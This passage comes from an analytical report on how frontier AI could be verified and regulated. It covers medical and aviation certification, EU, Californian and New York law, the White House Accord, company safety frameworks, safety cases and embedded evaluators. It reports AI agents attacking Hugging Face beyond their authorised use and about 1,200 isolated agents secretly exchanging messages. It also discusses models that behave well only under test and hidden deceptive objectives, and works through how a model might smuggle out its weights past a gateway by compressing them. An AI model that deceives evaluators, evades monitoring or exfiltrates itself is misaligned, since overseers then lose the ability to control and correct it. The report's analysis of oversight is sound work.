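Konrad and colleagues also rated credit, hiring, criminal justice, and autonomous vehicles and infrastructure. All five fields have at least one "low", so if "low" counts as missing, none currently does enough to authorise AI under the paper's own rule. The ratings are rough judgements, and a careful hospital could do better than its field. Even so, the six requirements are more a description of what societies could demand than of what they already do, which weakens the appeal to existing practice.

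The scoring also counts each requirement as either present or absent, so an independent check that finds 30% of faults could score the same as one that finds 95%. That difference can determine whether a clean result justifies release, as section 6 showed.

### How closely medicine watches its AI

Medicine's low rating for monitoring rests on a review of 692 AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Only 62 of the approval documents (9.0%) contained a prospective study for surveillance after release, meaning one that tracks the device's performance on new patients.

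Manufacturers of the other devices may still monitor them and must report serious injuries and malfunctions. But a device can become less accurate without malfunctioning. *The lucent yet opaque challenge of regulating artificial intelligence in radiology* gives the example of a hospital whose new MRI scanner has a stronger magnet and produces images that differ from those the AI was trained on. Studies after approval have revealed dangers in drugs and led to withdrawals, but radiology AI has mostly had no such systematic follow-up. The FDA's 2025 draft guidance, quoted in *From Bench to Bedside*, says only that manufacturers "should have" a plan for monitoring performance.

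Regulators also approve AI medical devices on less evidence than they require for drugs. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered trials. Only three had a trial whose main measure was something patients would notice, such as survival, serious illness or quality of life. Most AI devices reach the market because they are "substantially equivalent" to an existing device, which may itself have little evidence behind it. A new drug's maker has to show in clinical trials that the drug works. Regulating AI like drugs would therefore require many more trials.

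The harm done by the missing evidence is harder to estimate. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers 903 devices, of which manufacturers had recalled 43. The recall rate was 7.8% for devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% for devices with one. The gap shrinks after adjusting for other differences, such as whether the device includes hardware. For a typical device with no reported safety problems, the estimated chance of a recall within a year was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, with large uncertainty around both figures.

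The most common problem among the recalled devices, reported for 12 of them, concerned how people used them. Explaining the network's internals would probably not have helped much with that, but defining and monitoring how the devices were used might have. AI devices also don't look unusually dangerous so far. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that 5.8% had been recalled, a lower rate than for other devices approved by the same route. Weak monitoring could explain part of the lower rate, because unnoticed faults don't lead to recalls.

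### Why testing cannot certify an aircraft

Regulators require any failure that would be catastrophic for a large passenger aircraft to be rarer than about one per billion flight hours. By the 3/n rule in section 6, showing this by testing alone would take 3 billion flight hours without such a failure. A fleet of 10,000 aircraft flying day and night would need 34 years, and a change to the design could mean restarting the tests.

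Engineers reach such figures by reasoning about the design. Suppose an aircraft is in danger only if two sensors fail in the same hour, and each fails at most once in 100,000 hours. Engineers can establish the rate for one sensor with about 300,000 hours of testing, which is practical if they test many sensors at once. If the failures are independent, both sensors will fail in the same hour at most once in

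100,000 × 100,000 = 10 billion hours

Engineers don't have to observe 10 billion hours of operation if they know the design well enough to rule out a shared cause of failure, such as a single power supply that feeds both sensors.

This calculation doesn't work for two copies of the same program, because they make the same mistake on the same input. Certifiers therefore look at how critical software was developed. Developers have to trace each requirement for the aircraft down to requirements for the program and then to the code, test the code against those requirements, and account for any code that serves none of them. Nobody can do this for the weights of a trained network, which have no recorded purpose. A spike like the one in section 4 would be hard to miss in ordinary code, because a reviewer would ask what the line that caused it was for.

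A traceable design doesn't guarantee safety. Control software on Boeing's 737 MAX relied on a single sensor, and false readings made it push the aircraft's nose down. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. But people had written the design, so investigators could find the cause in it, and Boeing changed the software to compare two sensors.

Certifiers don't require a complete explanation of an aircraft, but they require far more than anyone can give for a leading AI model, so aircraft are a poor example of machinery that societies license without understanding it. Regulators can approve medical treatments with less understanding because a trial of a few thousand patients is often large enough to detect the harms that matter most. An AI company that needs a catastrophe to be extremely rare can't confirm that with a trial of that size, just as an aircraft maker can't, yet it understands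 its models only about as well as medical researchers understand their treatments.

### Machine learning under Europe's aviation rules

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is trying to fit trained networks into this system. In a paper for a September 2026 meeting of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) acknowledges that the behaviour of such systems may be hard to describe fully by breaking requirements down step by step. It sorts them by how much they leave to people:

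- **Level 0** gathers and analyses information without influencing a decision.
- **Level 1** helps a person gather information, analyse it or decide.
- **Level 2** decides or acts automatically while a person oversees it.
- **Level 3** operates with little or no human intervention at the time.

Under EASA's approach, a developer states what the system is for and its *operational domain*, the conditions it is meant to work in. The developer must then show that the training data represent those conditions, test unusual cases as well as normal ones, and monitor the system in service. The amount of evidence depends on the risk and on how much people rely on the output. A tool may not need separate approval if someone independently checks all its output.

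EASA insists that AI must not lower safety expectations, but its paper gives no method for showing that a trained network fails less than once in a billion hours. Formal verification could supply part of the evidence for networks as small as the collision-avoidance ones in section 3.

The rules are not yet in force. EASA published a first proposal in November 2025, partly in response to the EU's AI Act. It covers systems that assist people or work with them, and EASA expects it to maintain the current level of safety. The comment period closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet responded to the comments in September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal will adapt the rules to particular parts of aviation. A draft guidance paper from June extends EASA's work to Level 3.

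EASA is starting with systems whose mistakes a person has a chance to catch. One finalist in a contest it held in September helps pilots compare their options in flight, and its maker stresses that "the pilot remains the decision-maker". But the agency warns that putting a human "in the loop" isn't enough, because people can trust a system too much or too little.

### What changes with a general-purpose model

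An operational domain is fairly easy to state for a cockpit tool. It is harder to state for a chat assistant, which accepts any text, or for an agent with internet access, which can meet almost any situation. Konrad and colleagues reply that training a model for general purposes does not justify using it for everything, so each hospital or bank would need authorisation for what it does with the model. That works for a customer with one definite use, but less well for a public assistant, which is meant for open-ended use. It also assumes that the system will stay within its authorised use, which the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face did not do.

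Unlike surgeons, who mostly fail independently, copies of a model also fail together. Suppose each of 1,000 surgeons independently has a 1% chance of a dangerous blind spot. About ten will have it, and their colleagues may notice. If 1,000 hospitals all use one model with the same 1% chance, there is a 99% chance that no hospital is affected and a 1% chance that all are. The average number of affected hospitals is still ten, but in the bad case no hospital has a copy without the blind spot to compare with. An advantage of identical copies is that one test or correction applies to all of them. Drugs are a closer comparison than surgeons here, because a hidden fault in a pill can harm everyone who takes it, which is one reason drug regulators require trials. The seven objections that Konrad and colleagues answer in defending their proposal do not include this one.

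A model that can recognise a test could behave well only while it is being tested, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did. Volkswagen programmed them to detect official emissions tests and pollute less during them. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring exhaust on the road, and US regulators made the deception public in 2015. Road measurements worked because a car produces exhaust on every journey, whereas a model that misbehaves only when a rare opportunity arises gives monitors nothing to measure before then.

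Konrad and colleagues recommend using several independent groups of evaluators, with criteria fixed in advance and disagreements published. As section 6 showed, this helps only if the groups miss different things. They also accept that inspecting a model's internals is plausibly the most direct way to detect a deceptive objective, and that such evidence is necessary wherever nothing else is reliable. This is a large concession, because it means some deployment decisions may need an explanation. They still deny that an explanation would be enough, and cite the medical triage study from section 4. The failed attempts to correct the models in that study support their view.

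Revocation can prevent later failures but not the first. Regulators grounded the 737 MAX worldwide after the second crash, and half of the recalled devices in Ren and colleagues' study had been on the market for more than 15 months. Societies tolerate this when the first failures are limited and somebody notices them. If the first failure is an engineered epidemic, withdrawing the model's licence afterwards achieves very little. It is also impossible to recall weights that people have already downloaded. Konrad and colleagues say that responsibility then passes to whoever builds the model into a product. Regulators can enforce this on a hospital by threatening its licence, but not on a criminal who has no licence.

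Their six requirements set no limit on how bad or permanent a failure could be, and leave that judgement to the authorising institution. But where nobody can check a system's outputs, the system may only advise a named person who is accountable for the decision, and may not act alone. A company that applied this rule to its agents would have to have a person decide on every consequential action that nobody can check, and would lose much of the speed that makes agents worth using.

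## What laws, companies and current proposals require

None of the main AI laws, agreements and company policies requires a formal proof that a model is safe, and none makes release depend on understanding its internals. They require tests, documents and reports, mostly from the company that built the model, and they fall short of the six requirements for authorising a use in section 7. They differ in what somebody has to establish, what evidence counts and who checks it:

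| Instrument | What somebody must establish | Accepted evidence | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | People can interpret and oversee a high-risk system | Documents, instructions, test results | Mostly the provider, then national authorities |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | The provider has assessed and reduced the risks of a very capable model | Evaluations, including attacks on the model | The provider, then the EU's AI Office |
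| California's SB 53 | The developer has a plan for catastrophic risk and follows it | The developer's own reports | The state's Attorney General |
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed) | The model poses no unreasonable risk of critical harm | Tests, a safety protocol, a yearly audit | An outside auditor and the Attorney General |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as SB 53 | Much the same as SB 53 | A new state office and the Attorney General |
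| White House Accord | The company's controls work as intended | Internal and external assessments | A committee of the company's own board |

### Europe asks for outputs that people can interpret

The EU AI Act of 2024 treats a system as high-risk because of its use, such as screening job applicants or scoring borrowers. Article 13 requires the provider to make such a system transparent enough for the organisations using it to interpret its output. Under Article 14, the people who oversee it must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it.

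These duties concern outputs. A bank could probably meet them without explaining what the model's weights compute, as long as its loan officers knew that a score of 620 means a 4% chance of default, which facts about the applicant counted most, and for which applicants the score is unreliable. Article 14 mentions interpretation tools but sets no standard of accuracy for them. As Seth and Sankarapu point out, a picture highlighting the words that influenced an answer could satisfy the article's wording without giving anyone good reason to think they understand the answer.

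Providers check their own compliance for seven of the eight categories of high-risk use in the Act's Annex III. For the eighth, biometrics such as face recognition, an outside body may do the checking. That body can demand the trained model and its parameters only after every other reasonable way of checking has failed, and this is about as close as the Act comes to requiring evidence from a model's internals.

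The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due in August 2026, but an amending regulation moved the date for most Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, according to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*. Rules for AI inside some products the EU already regulates, such as toys, will follow in August 2028. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks they mostly gave the EU more time. It needed that time partly because the technical standards, which tell companies how to comply in practice, were late.

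Article 55 covers general-purpose models that pose a *systemic risk*, which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. It has applied since August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, attack it to find weaknesses, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

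A voluntary code of practice, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed, fills in the details. Signatories have to explain in a report why they consider the remaining risk acceptable and what would invalidate that reasoning. Because Article 55 uses the phrase "state of the art", it could require interpretability without any change to the law if interpretability became a standard way of evaluating models.

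### What California and New York left out

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. These developers must publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risk. This is roughly the risk that a model contributes to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. With each new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and state the extent to which outsiders were involved. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days.

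SB 53 does not define how much risk is too much or name a test that a model must pass. The developer decides both in its own framework, which it must then follow. The Attorney General can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and violations include breaking that framework and making materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Seth and Sankarapu are therefore mistaken when they state that SB 53 has no civil penalties. The penalties give a developer a reason to promise little, because "we test for deception" is much easier to comply with than "our tests catch 90% of planted deception". A developer can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

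One clause indirectly addresses hidden objectives. Developers must report when a model deceives them in order to undermine their controls or monitoring, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk. This duty begins only when someone notices the deception, so a developer that misses it because of poor detection methods has nothing to report.

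SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have gone further by prohibiting the release of a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. Developers would also have needed a way to shut the model down completely and an outside audit every year. The bill would still not have required proof of safety. An earlier draft required "reasonable assurance" of safety, which it defined as less than full or practical certainty.

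The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 contained a similar prohibition, barring developers from deploying a frontier model if this would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to amend it along the lines of SB 53, and the amendments removed the prohibition. The amended law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is stricter than California's in some ways, since developers have 72 hours to report an incident and a new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee them.

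Both states dropped the rule that would have required someone to judge whether a model was safe enough, and adopted disclosure rules instead. This makes compliance easier to check, because anyone can see whether a company has published a framework, but a company can comply fully and still release a dangerous model.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It has four layers, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

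1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and makes sure they do not break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives all the reports and oversees the fixes.

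The Accord created no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding, and Basu (2026) writes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that it made self-regulation the federal government's response to the year's safety failures. Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start".

Under the third layer, the auditor judges whether the controls are "operating as intended", as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), so the result depends on what the company intended. If the company meant its monitor to read a tenth of its agents' transcripts, a monitor that reads a tenth passes, because the Accord does not say how good a control has to be. The auditor could still have caught one fault in the Hugging Face case, where OpenAI's monitoring system was not running at all.

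The federal government also has a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, which supports an executive order of 2 June. The government had not published the framework by 9 September, so outsiders could not assess it on the same questions. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), which a coalition of advocates sent to Trump that day, asked for its release.

### What the companies require of themselves

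The leading companies' own frameworks share a basic design. Each company lists dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. It tests each new model for these abilities and adds safeguards when a model reaches a set level of ability.

| Framework | What the company must establish | Accepted evidence | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3 (February 2026) | How much risk its models pose, given its safeguards | Regular Risk Reports drawing on tests, alignment assessments and argument | Anthropic's leadership, with outside review of some reports |
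| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm | A report on capabilities and another on safeguards | OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal safety group |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | Severe risks are down to an acceptable level | Evaluations and a safety case | Internal governance bodies |

None of the three sets a minimum standard for evidence from a model's internals. Anthropic uses such evidence in its audits but does not require a model to pass an interpretability test before release. In its framework, DeepMind suggests automated monitoring of the written reasoning of models that might deceive their developers. It says more research is needed on what to do once models can reason in ways people cannot monitor.

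Before February 2026, Anthropic had committed to stop training or deploying a model if it could not put the necessary safeguards in place. Version 3 of its policy dropped that unilateral commitment and separated what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace. A related clause in OpenAI's framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

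The argument about rivals may be right, but it changes what outsiders can rely on. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that in November Anthropic postponed training its next model until January to improve its security and alignment work. It did so voluntarily, nine months after giving up its promise to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Regulators and customers may welcome the delay and the statement, but they cannot tell from either which test result would lead the company to stop.

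### How a safety case works

DeepMind's framework relies on a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people in 1988. The operator has to make the argument, and the regulator looks for flaws in it.

A safety case starts with one claim and breaks it into smaller ones until each is small enough to support with evidence. Suppose a company wants to use a new model to write code internally for 90 days and worries that the model might smuggle out a copy of its own weights. The top claim is that no usable copy can leave the building in that time. The company supports it like this:

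1. The weights take up 1,000 gigabytes, as anyone can see from the files.
2. All outgoing data passes through one gateway, which blocks everything after 2 gigabytes a day. The evidence is the network's design, plus a formal proof about the gateway's software.
3. Nobody will raise the limit, because a change needs two managers' approval.
4. At most 180 gigabytes can therefore leave in 90 days, which is less than a fifth of the weights.

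A good reviewer would object that the copy does not have to be exact. If each weight takes 16 bits, rounding it to 2 bits shrinks the file to 125 gigabytes, which is within the gateway's limit. The rounded copy would work less well but might still be usable. The company could respond by cutting the limit to half a gigabyte a day, or 45 gigabytes in all, which is too little even for one bit per weight.

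This is a *control* argument, because it holds whatever the model is trying to do. The company could instead argue that the model cannot smuggle out its weights, which rests on capability tests, or that it would not try, which rests on an absence claim. Control looks like the best option for a model that nobody understands. But Seth and Sankarapu point out that it doesn't establish what many laws require, because it limits the risk from one way of using a model and shows nothing about the model itself. It also doesn't carry over to a public assistant, whose purpose is to send text to strangers.

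Small doubts add up in a safety case. If the case depends on five claims, each 95% likely to be true, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 25%. The most dangerous claim may be one that nobody wrote down, such as "there is only one gateway". In July, OpenAI meant to keep its agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages.

The people writing a safety case may also believe the system is safe before they start. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but the official review found that the people who wrote it had missed the danger, partly because everybody assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe. A company that wants to release a model soon is at least as tempted to assume that the model is safe.

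### The audit gap

In May 2026, Seth and Sankarapu named a general problem with all these rules, the *audit gap*. This is the distance between the access to a model that a rule's accepted evidence presumes and the access that independent evaluators have. They put access on a scale of five levels:

1. sending the model prompts;
2. also reading the company's documents;
3. partial access to internals, such as activations;
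4. full access to the weights, training data and training process;
5. access that a state obtains by law.

They then coded 21 laws, standards and policies by whether outsiders could check what each one presumes:

| Code | Meaning | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Green and amber | Evaluators can routinely check some of the claims | 1 (Singapore's AI Verify) |
| Amber | They could check in part, with better-organised access | 16 |
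| Red | They would need access that is not available at scale | 3 (the EU's high-risk rules, SB 53, SB 1047) |
| Not coded | | 1 (a UN resolution) |

Singapore did best because it asked for less. Its toolkit tests properties such as bias and robustness on specified inputs, and anyone with ordinary access to the system can repeat the measurements.

This reflects the paper's central distinction. Tests can settle whether a model's bias is within a set limit, and they can show that it has some ability, since one success is enough. They cannot establish that a model has no hidden objective or never deceives, for the reason given in section 6. The paper's table of claim types omits the claim that a model *lacks* a dangerous ability, although many release decisions depend on it. A model that fails to design a pathogen in a test may still be able to do so, because the testers may have prompted it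 poorly or the model may have held back. Elsewhere, Seth and Sankarapu do include limits on catastrophic capability among the things that tests cannot verify.

Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that their coding is partly a judgement, since somebody has to decide what access an evaluator should be expected to have. They checked only four of the 21 rows against the primary legal text. They report that recoding the five most debatable amber rows would not change the overall result. Still, they code SB 53 red and Article 55 amber, although they presume the same level of access for both, prompts plus documents. They code SB 53 red because they think the evidence it requires cannot support the claims they read into it, including the absence of hidden objectives. But the law requires a developer to explain how it assessed the risk, not to establish that hidden objectives are absent.

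Two gaps can prevent evaluators from checking a claim. They may lack access, which a company can fix by giving them more. Or the evidence may not support the claim even with full access, in which case nobody, including the company, can check it. Seth and Sankarapu also concede that part of the gap may be deliberate, because regulators in other fields often require a responsible process when they cannot verify the outcome. They object to people then treating evidence of a responsible process as evidence that the model is safe.

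### Mechanistic auditing

To narrow the gap, Seth and Sankarapu propose a pilot that would add evidence from internals to the voluntary tests that outside evaluators already run. It would work as follows:

1. The company makes a claim of the form "the model reliably does this in that context", such as refusing detailed help with biological weapons.
2. It supplies a probe that detects such requests, an activation-patching result showing which components cause the refusals, and a comparison showing that the mechanism appeared during safety training.
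3. An independent body sets minimum scores in advance. The probe must rank a random positive case above a random negative one at least 95% of the time, for example.
4. The evaluator repeats the analysis in a sealed computing environment, so the weights stay secret, and within a fixed computing budget.
5. The evaluator publishes the outcome, including any failure to reproduce the company's results.

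Most of this seems feasible now for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For models above about 400 billion, Seth and Sankarapu call the full version aspirational.

The pilot is well designed, especially the rule about publishing failures, but it does not cover the claims that motivated it. An evaluator must be able to decide every claim on a set of test cases, which rules out claims like "the model has no hidden objective". The remaining claims are close to the refusal example in section 1, but better documented. The probe threshold is also not very demanding. In the medical triage study in section 4, the probe scored 98.2%, while the model missed more than a quarter of the hazards even by the more generous count. The pilot also requires ordinary refusal rates, which would expose a failure like that, but the evidence would then come from the refusal test, not the probe.

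Seth and Sankarapu take seriously the objection that weak tests would simply give way to weak interpretability. They hope that three kinds of evidence will be harder to fool than one, and if the pilot fails, they want lawmakers to ask developers for narrower claims. They also list what would make them substantially revise their position within two or three years:

- evaluators routinely catch hidden objectives before release using tests alone;
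- pilots show that evidence from internals is no better than good tests at telling an aligned model from one that is cleverly misaligned;
- oversight bodies routinely accept evidence of a responsible process as sufficient for absence claims about catastrophic risk.

The first two would be evidence against them. The last one is odd, because a regulator accepting weak evidence does not make that evidence stronger.

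### Evaluators inside the companies

A rival proposal is to give outside evaluators access by placing them inside the company. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun working with access like an employee's. According to Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, the team's six members can publish their conclusions without Anthropic having a veto, though EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

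Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, argued for this in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which happened much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every deployment, and testers cannot learn this by prompting the model. Evaluation awareness makes tests of the final version even less reliable.

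Embedded evaluators with employee-like access could fill in several of the unknowns in section 6. They could find out whether the monitoring was switched on and how many audits a model failed before it passed one. In that section's example, the earlier failures triple the remaining chance of a hidden objective. But the evaluators cannot learn more than the company's own staff can, and the staff have no reliable way to rule out a hidden objective.

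How to keep evaluators independent is also unsettled. Anthropic believes evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it. According to its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic has engaged the consultancy Accenture, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Accenture earns money by helping businesses deploy AI, so it has some interest in models being fit to deploy. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to pay them.

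### Amodei's five principles and an industry standard

On 30 November, Amodei proposed that the United States put such checks into law. Earlier in 2026, Amodei had compared frontier models with aircraft and called for testing and audits modelled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration. The new essay has five principles, which Stanton sets out:

1. Companies must assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally, and must disclose serious incidents.
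2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, must test frontier models. The government can block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public is unacceptable.
3. Every frontier company must admit embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit prevents AI from improving itself without human involvement. One option is a waiting period before a much more capable model may help to build its successors.
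5. Legislation moderates how fast capabilities advance across the industry, which Amodei thinks has to slow down.

Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and wants companies to remain liable for harm even when they comply with it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) agrees on both points, though he considers Anthropic's safety standards woefully inadequate.

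The second principle would change the most, because it would restore the power to block a model, which California and New York gave up, and extend that power to internal use. But someone would have to decide what makes a risk unacceptable and what evidence would show it. Tests alone cannot show that catastrophic failures are as rare as aircraft regulators require, and a model has no traceable design to supply the missing evidence (section 7). In practice, the agency could block models that behave badly in tests, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, but would have to use its judgement about other models.

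Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a version of the fourth principle. It now waits 14 days after training a model before letting it do research to improve future models. That should give its researchers more time than the 24 hours they had for their first check of Mythos Preview, if they spend it investigating. Congress is unlikely to require anything similar. Democrats take control of both houses in January, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton to expect a presidential veto.

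The industry could also write its own standards. The Accord's signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, which may later become law. American nuclear operators did something similar after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, when they founded an institute that inspects and rates every plant. The institute can enforce its standards because its ratings affect the plants' insurance costs and because a federal regulator can shut a plant down. An AI standards body would currently have neither means of enforcement, and Amodei argues that self-regulation is not enough because a single company that doesn't cooperate can put the public at risk.

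### Cotra's objection

In the September 2026 essay discussed in section 6, Cotra argued that talk of verification and auditing is premature, because an auditor needs a precise claim to check and companies have not supplied one about losing control of AI. No company makes a set of public claims that covers the important questions. Before anyone can agree on standards, people need a shared picture of how large the risk is, what companies are doing about it and how well that works.

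Cotra wants outsiders to spend less effort grading safety cases and more on producing evidence, by forming hypotheses about the risk and finding ways to test them. Publishing that evidence would also help the companies. Competitors rarely share details in private, so they learn how others train or monitor their models mainly from publications. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from speed, could also contribute and judge whether an investigation was thorough or too lenient.

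The objection is strong against the Accord, under which an auditor checks controls whose purpose the company defines, and against any agency that would have to approve models next year. It is weaker against embedded evaluators, since METR's team can gather evidence without waiting for a standard. Nor does it apply to every claim. "Severe misalignment is very unlikely" gives an auditor little to work with, but a company could instead claim this:

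*Our monitor reads at least 99% of our agents' transcripts within an hour and flags at least 80% of the sabotage that outside testers plant in them.*

An evaluator could check both numbers in a few weeks. They would provide a detection rate, which the calculation in section 6 needs and companies seldom publish. They would not show that the model is safe, and sabotage that a model devised itself might be harder to spot than planted sabotage. No law requires a company to put such a sentence in its framework, but a company that did so would be legally bound by it, because SB 53 already penalises a developer for breaking its own framework.

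## The case for deploying transformative AI without verification

Waiting for better evidence about a model has a price, because people go without the model in the meantime. Supporters and opponents of an early deployment can use the same comparison. Deploying now beats waiting when

cost of delay > fall in risk that waiting buys × loss if things go wrong

In section 6, a clean audit left a 2.3% chance that a model had a hidden objective, and a second, independent audit cut this to 0.5%. Suppose that a hidden objective would certainly lead to disaster, and that delaying the release for the second audit causes a loss of 1 unit. Waiting lowers the risk of disaster by 1.8 percentage points. If a disaster causes a loss of 50 units, waiting prevents an average loss of 0.018 × 50 = 0.9 units. This is less than the loss from the delay, so the company should deploy. If a disaster causes a loss of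 1,000 units, waiting prevents an average loss of 18 units, so the company should wait. Waiting is the better choice when the loss from a disaster is more than about 56 units.

In the same disaster, the company's owners might lose 50 units, which is everything they have invested, and the public might lose 1,000. An owner who counts only the company's loss would deploy, while everybody else would want the company to wait. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish actors would accept a higher risk. Better safety methods may then fail to lower the total risk, because a selfish company may respond by deploying a model it would otherwise have held back.

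People dispute every input to the calculation. The harm from delay depends on how quickly a model's abilities would lead to cures or economic growth. The fall in risk depends on how much safety researchers learn in a month, which nobody has measured. The size of the loss depends on whether people not yet born are included.

Waiting can also raise other risks. A *superintelligence*, an AI far more capable than people at almost everything, might protect the world from dangers such as engineered pathogens, so delaying it would leave the world exposed for longer. McAleese (2022) concludes in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that delay tends to lower the total risk only if the risk from AI is high compared with other risks.

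### Proof as a permanent ban

One argument for deploying without verification is that nobody will ever have it:

1. Nobody can prove that a large neural network is safe, and this will not change soon, if ever.
2. A rule that requires proof is therefore a permanent ban.
3. A permanent ban would be worse than deployment.

Dean Ball gives a reason to think the difficulty is permanent. In the Hyperdimensional essay discussed in section 1, he borrows Wolfram's idea that networks are powerful partly because they use computations no person can summarise. If so, making them easier to explain would make them weaker. Ball expects networks to become fairly but never perfectly predictable, and he thinks rules that require perfect explanations will age badly. Nanda told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he no longer expected interpretability, or anything else, to guarantee that a model is not deceptive. He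 compared this to guaranteeing that someone will never betray you.

Requiring proof would probably keep such models out of use indefinitely, which is a good reason to reject that rule. But few people still propose it. None of the laws and company policies in section 8 requires proof, and ARIA, which once hoped to persuade governments to require it, has changed its plan.

Nearly everyone accepts ordinary software without proof that it is correct. A company that makes a web browser tests it, releases it to a small share of users, watches for crashes and sends out fixes. This gives the company good evidence about the failures that matter, because they are common enough to observe and small enough to repair. If it released the browser untested, it would be deploying without adequate evidence. The dispute about transformative AI is mostly about what evidence counts as adequate.

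Even prominent opponents of a slowdown want some evidence. David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, said that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" and that developers are responsible for making their products safe, according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026). He prefers product liability to a system of government approval as a way to discipline the companies, Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. He also supports standards for transparency and audits, provided the auditors are truly independent, according to a Chinese account of one interview, 凤凰网's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026).

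Liability works best for harm that a company can pay for. A company that does ten times as much damage as it is worth goes bankrupt and pays for at most a tenth of the damage, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent harm on that scale.

### A monthly limit on risk

A limit on risk is one standard that falls short of proof. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggests that outside assessors could hold each leading company to a maximum chance of existential catastrophe, for example 1% a month. Over 30 months, that limit would allow a single company a 26% chance of causing such a catastrophe.

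Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, uses an economic model to ask whether a company could stay near this limit without losing its lead. The numbers come from the AI Futures Project's judgements, not from measurements:

1. Without any protection, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the limit allows.
2. Safety research would therefore have to halve the danger about 5.8 times.
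3. Each halving takes 2.9 months if the company devotes all its computing power to safety, so the research takes at least 17 months.
4. Development takes 18 months at full speed, and a rival would need about a year to catch up, so the company has 30 months in all.

This looks feasible, but if safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no plan can meet both the limit and the deadline.

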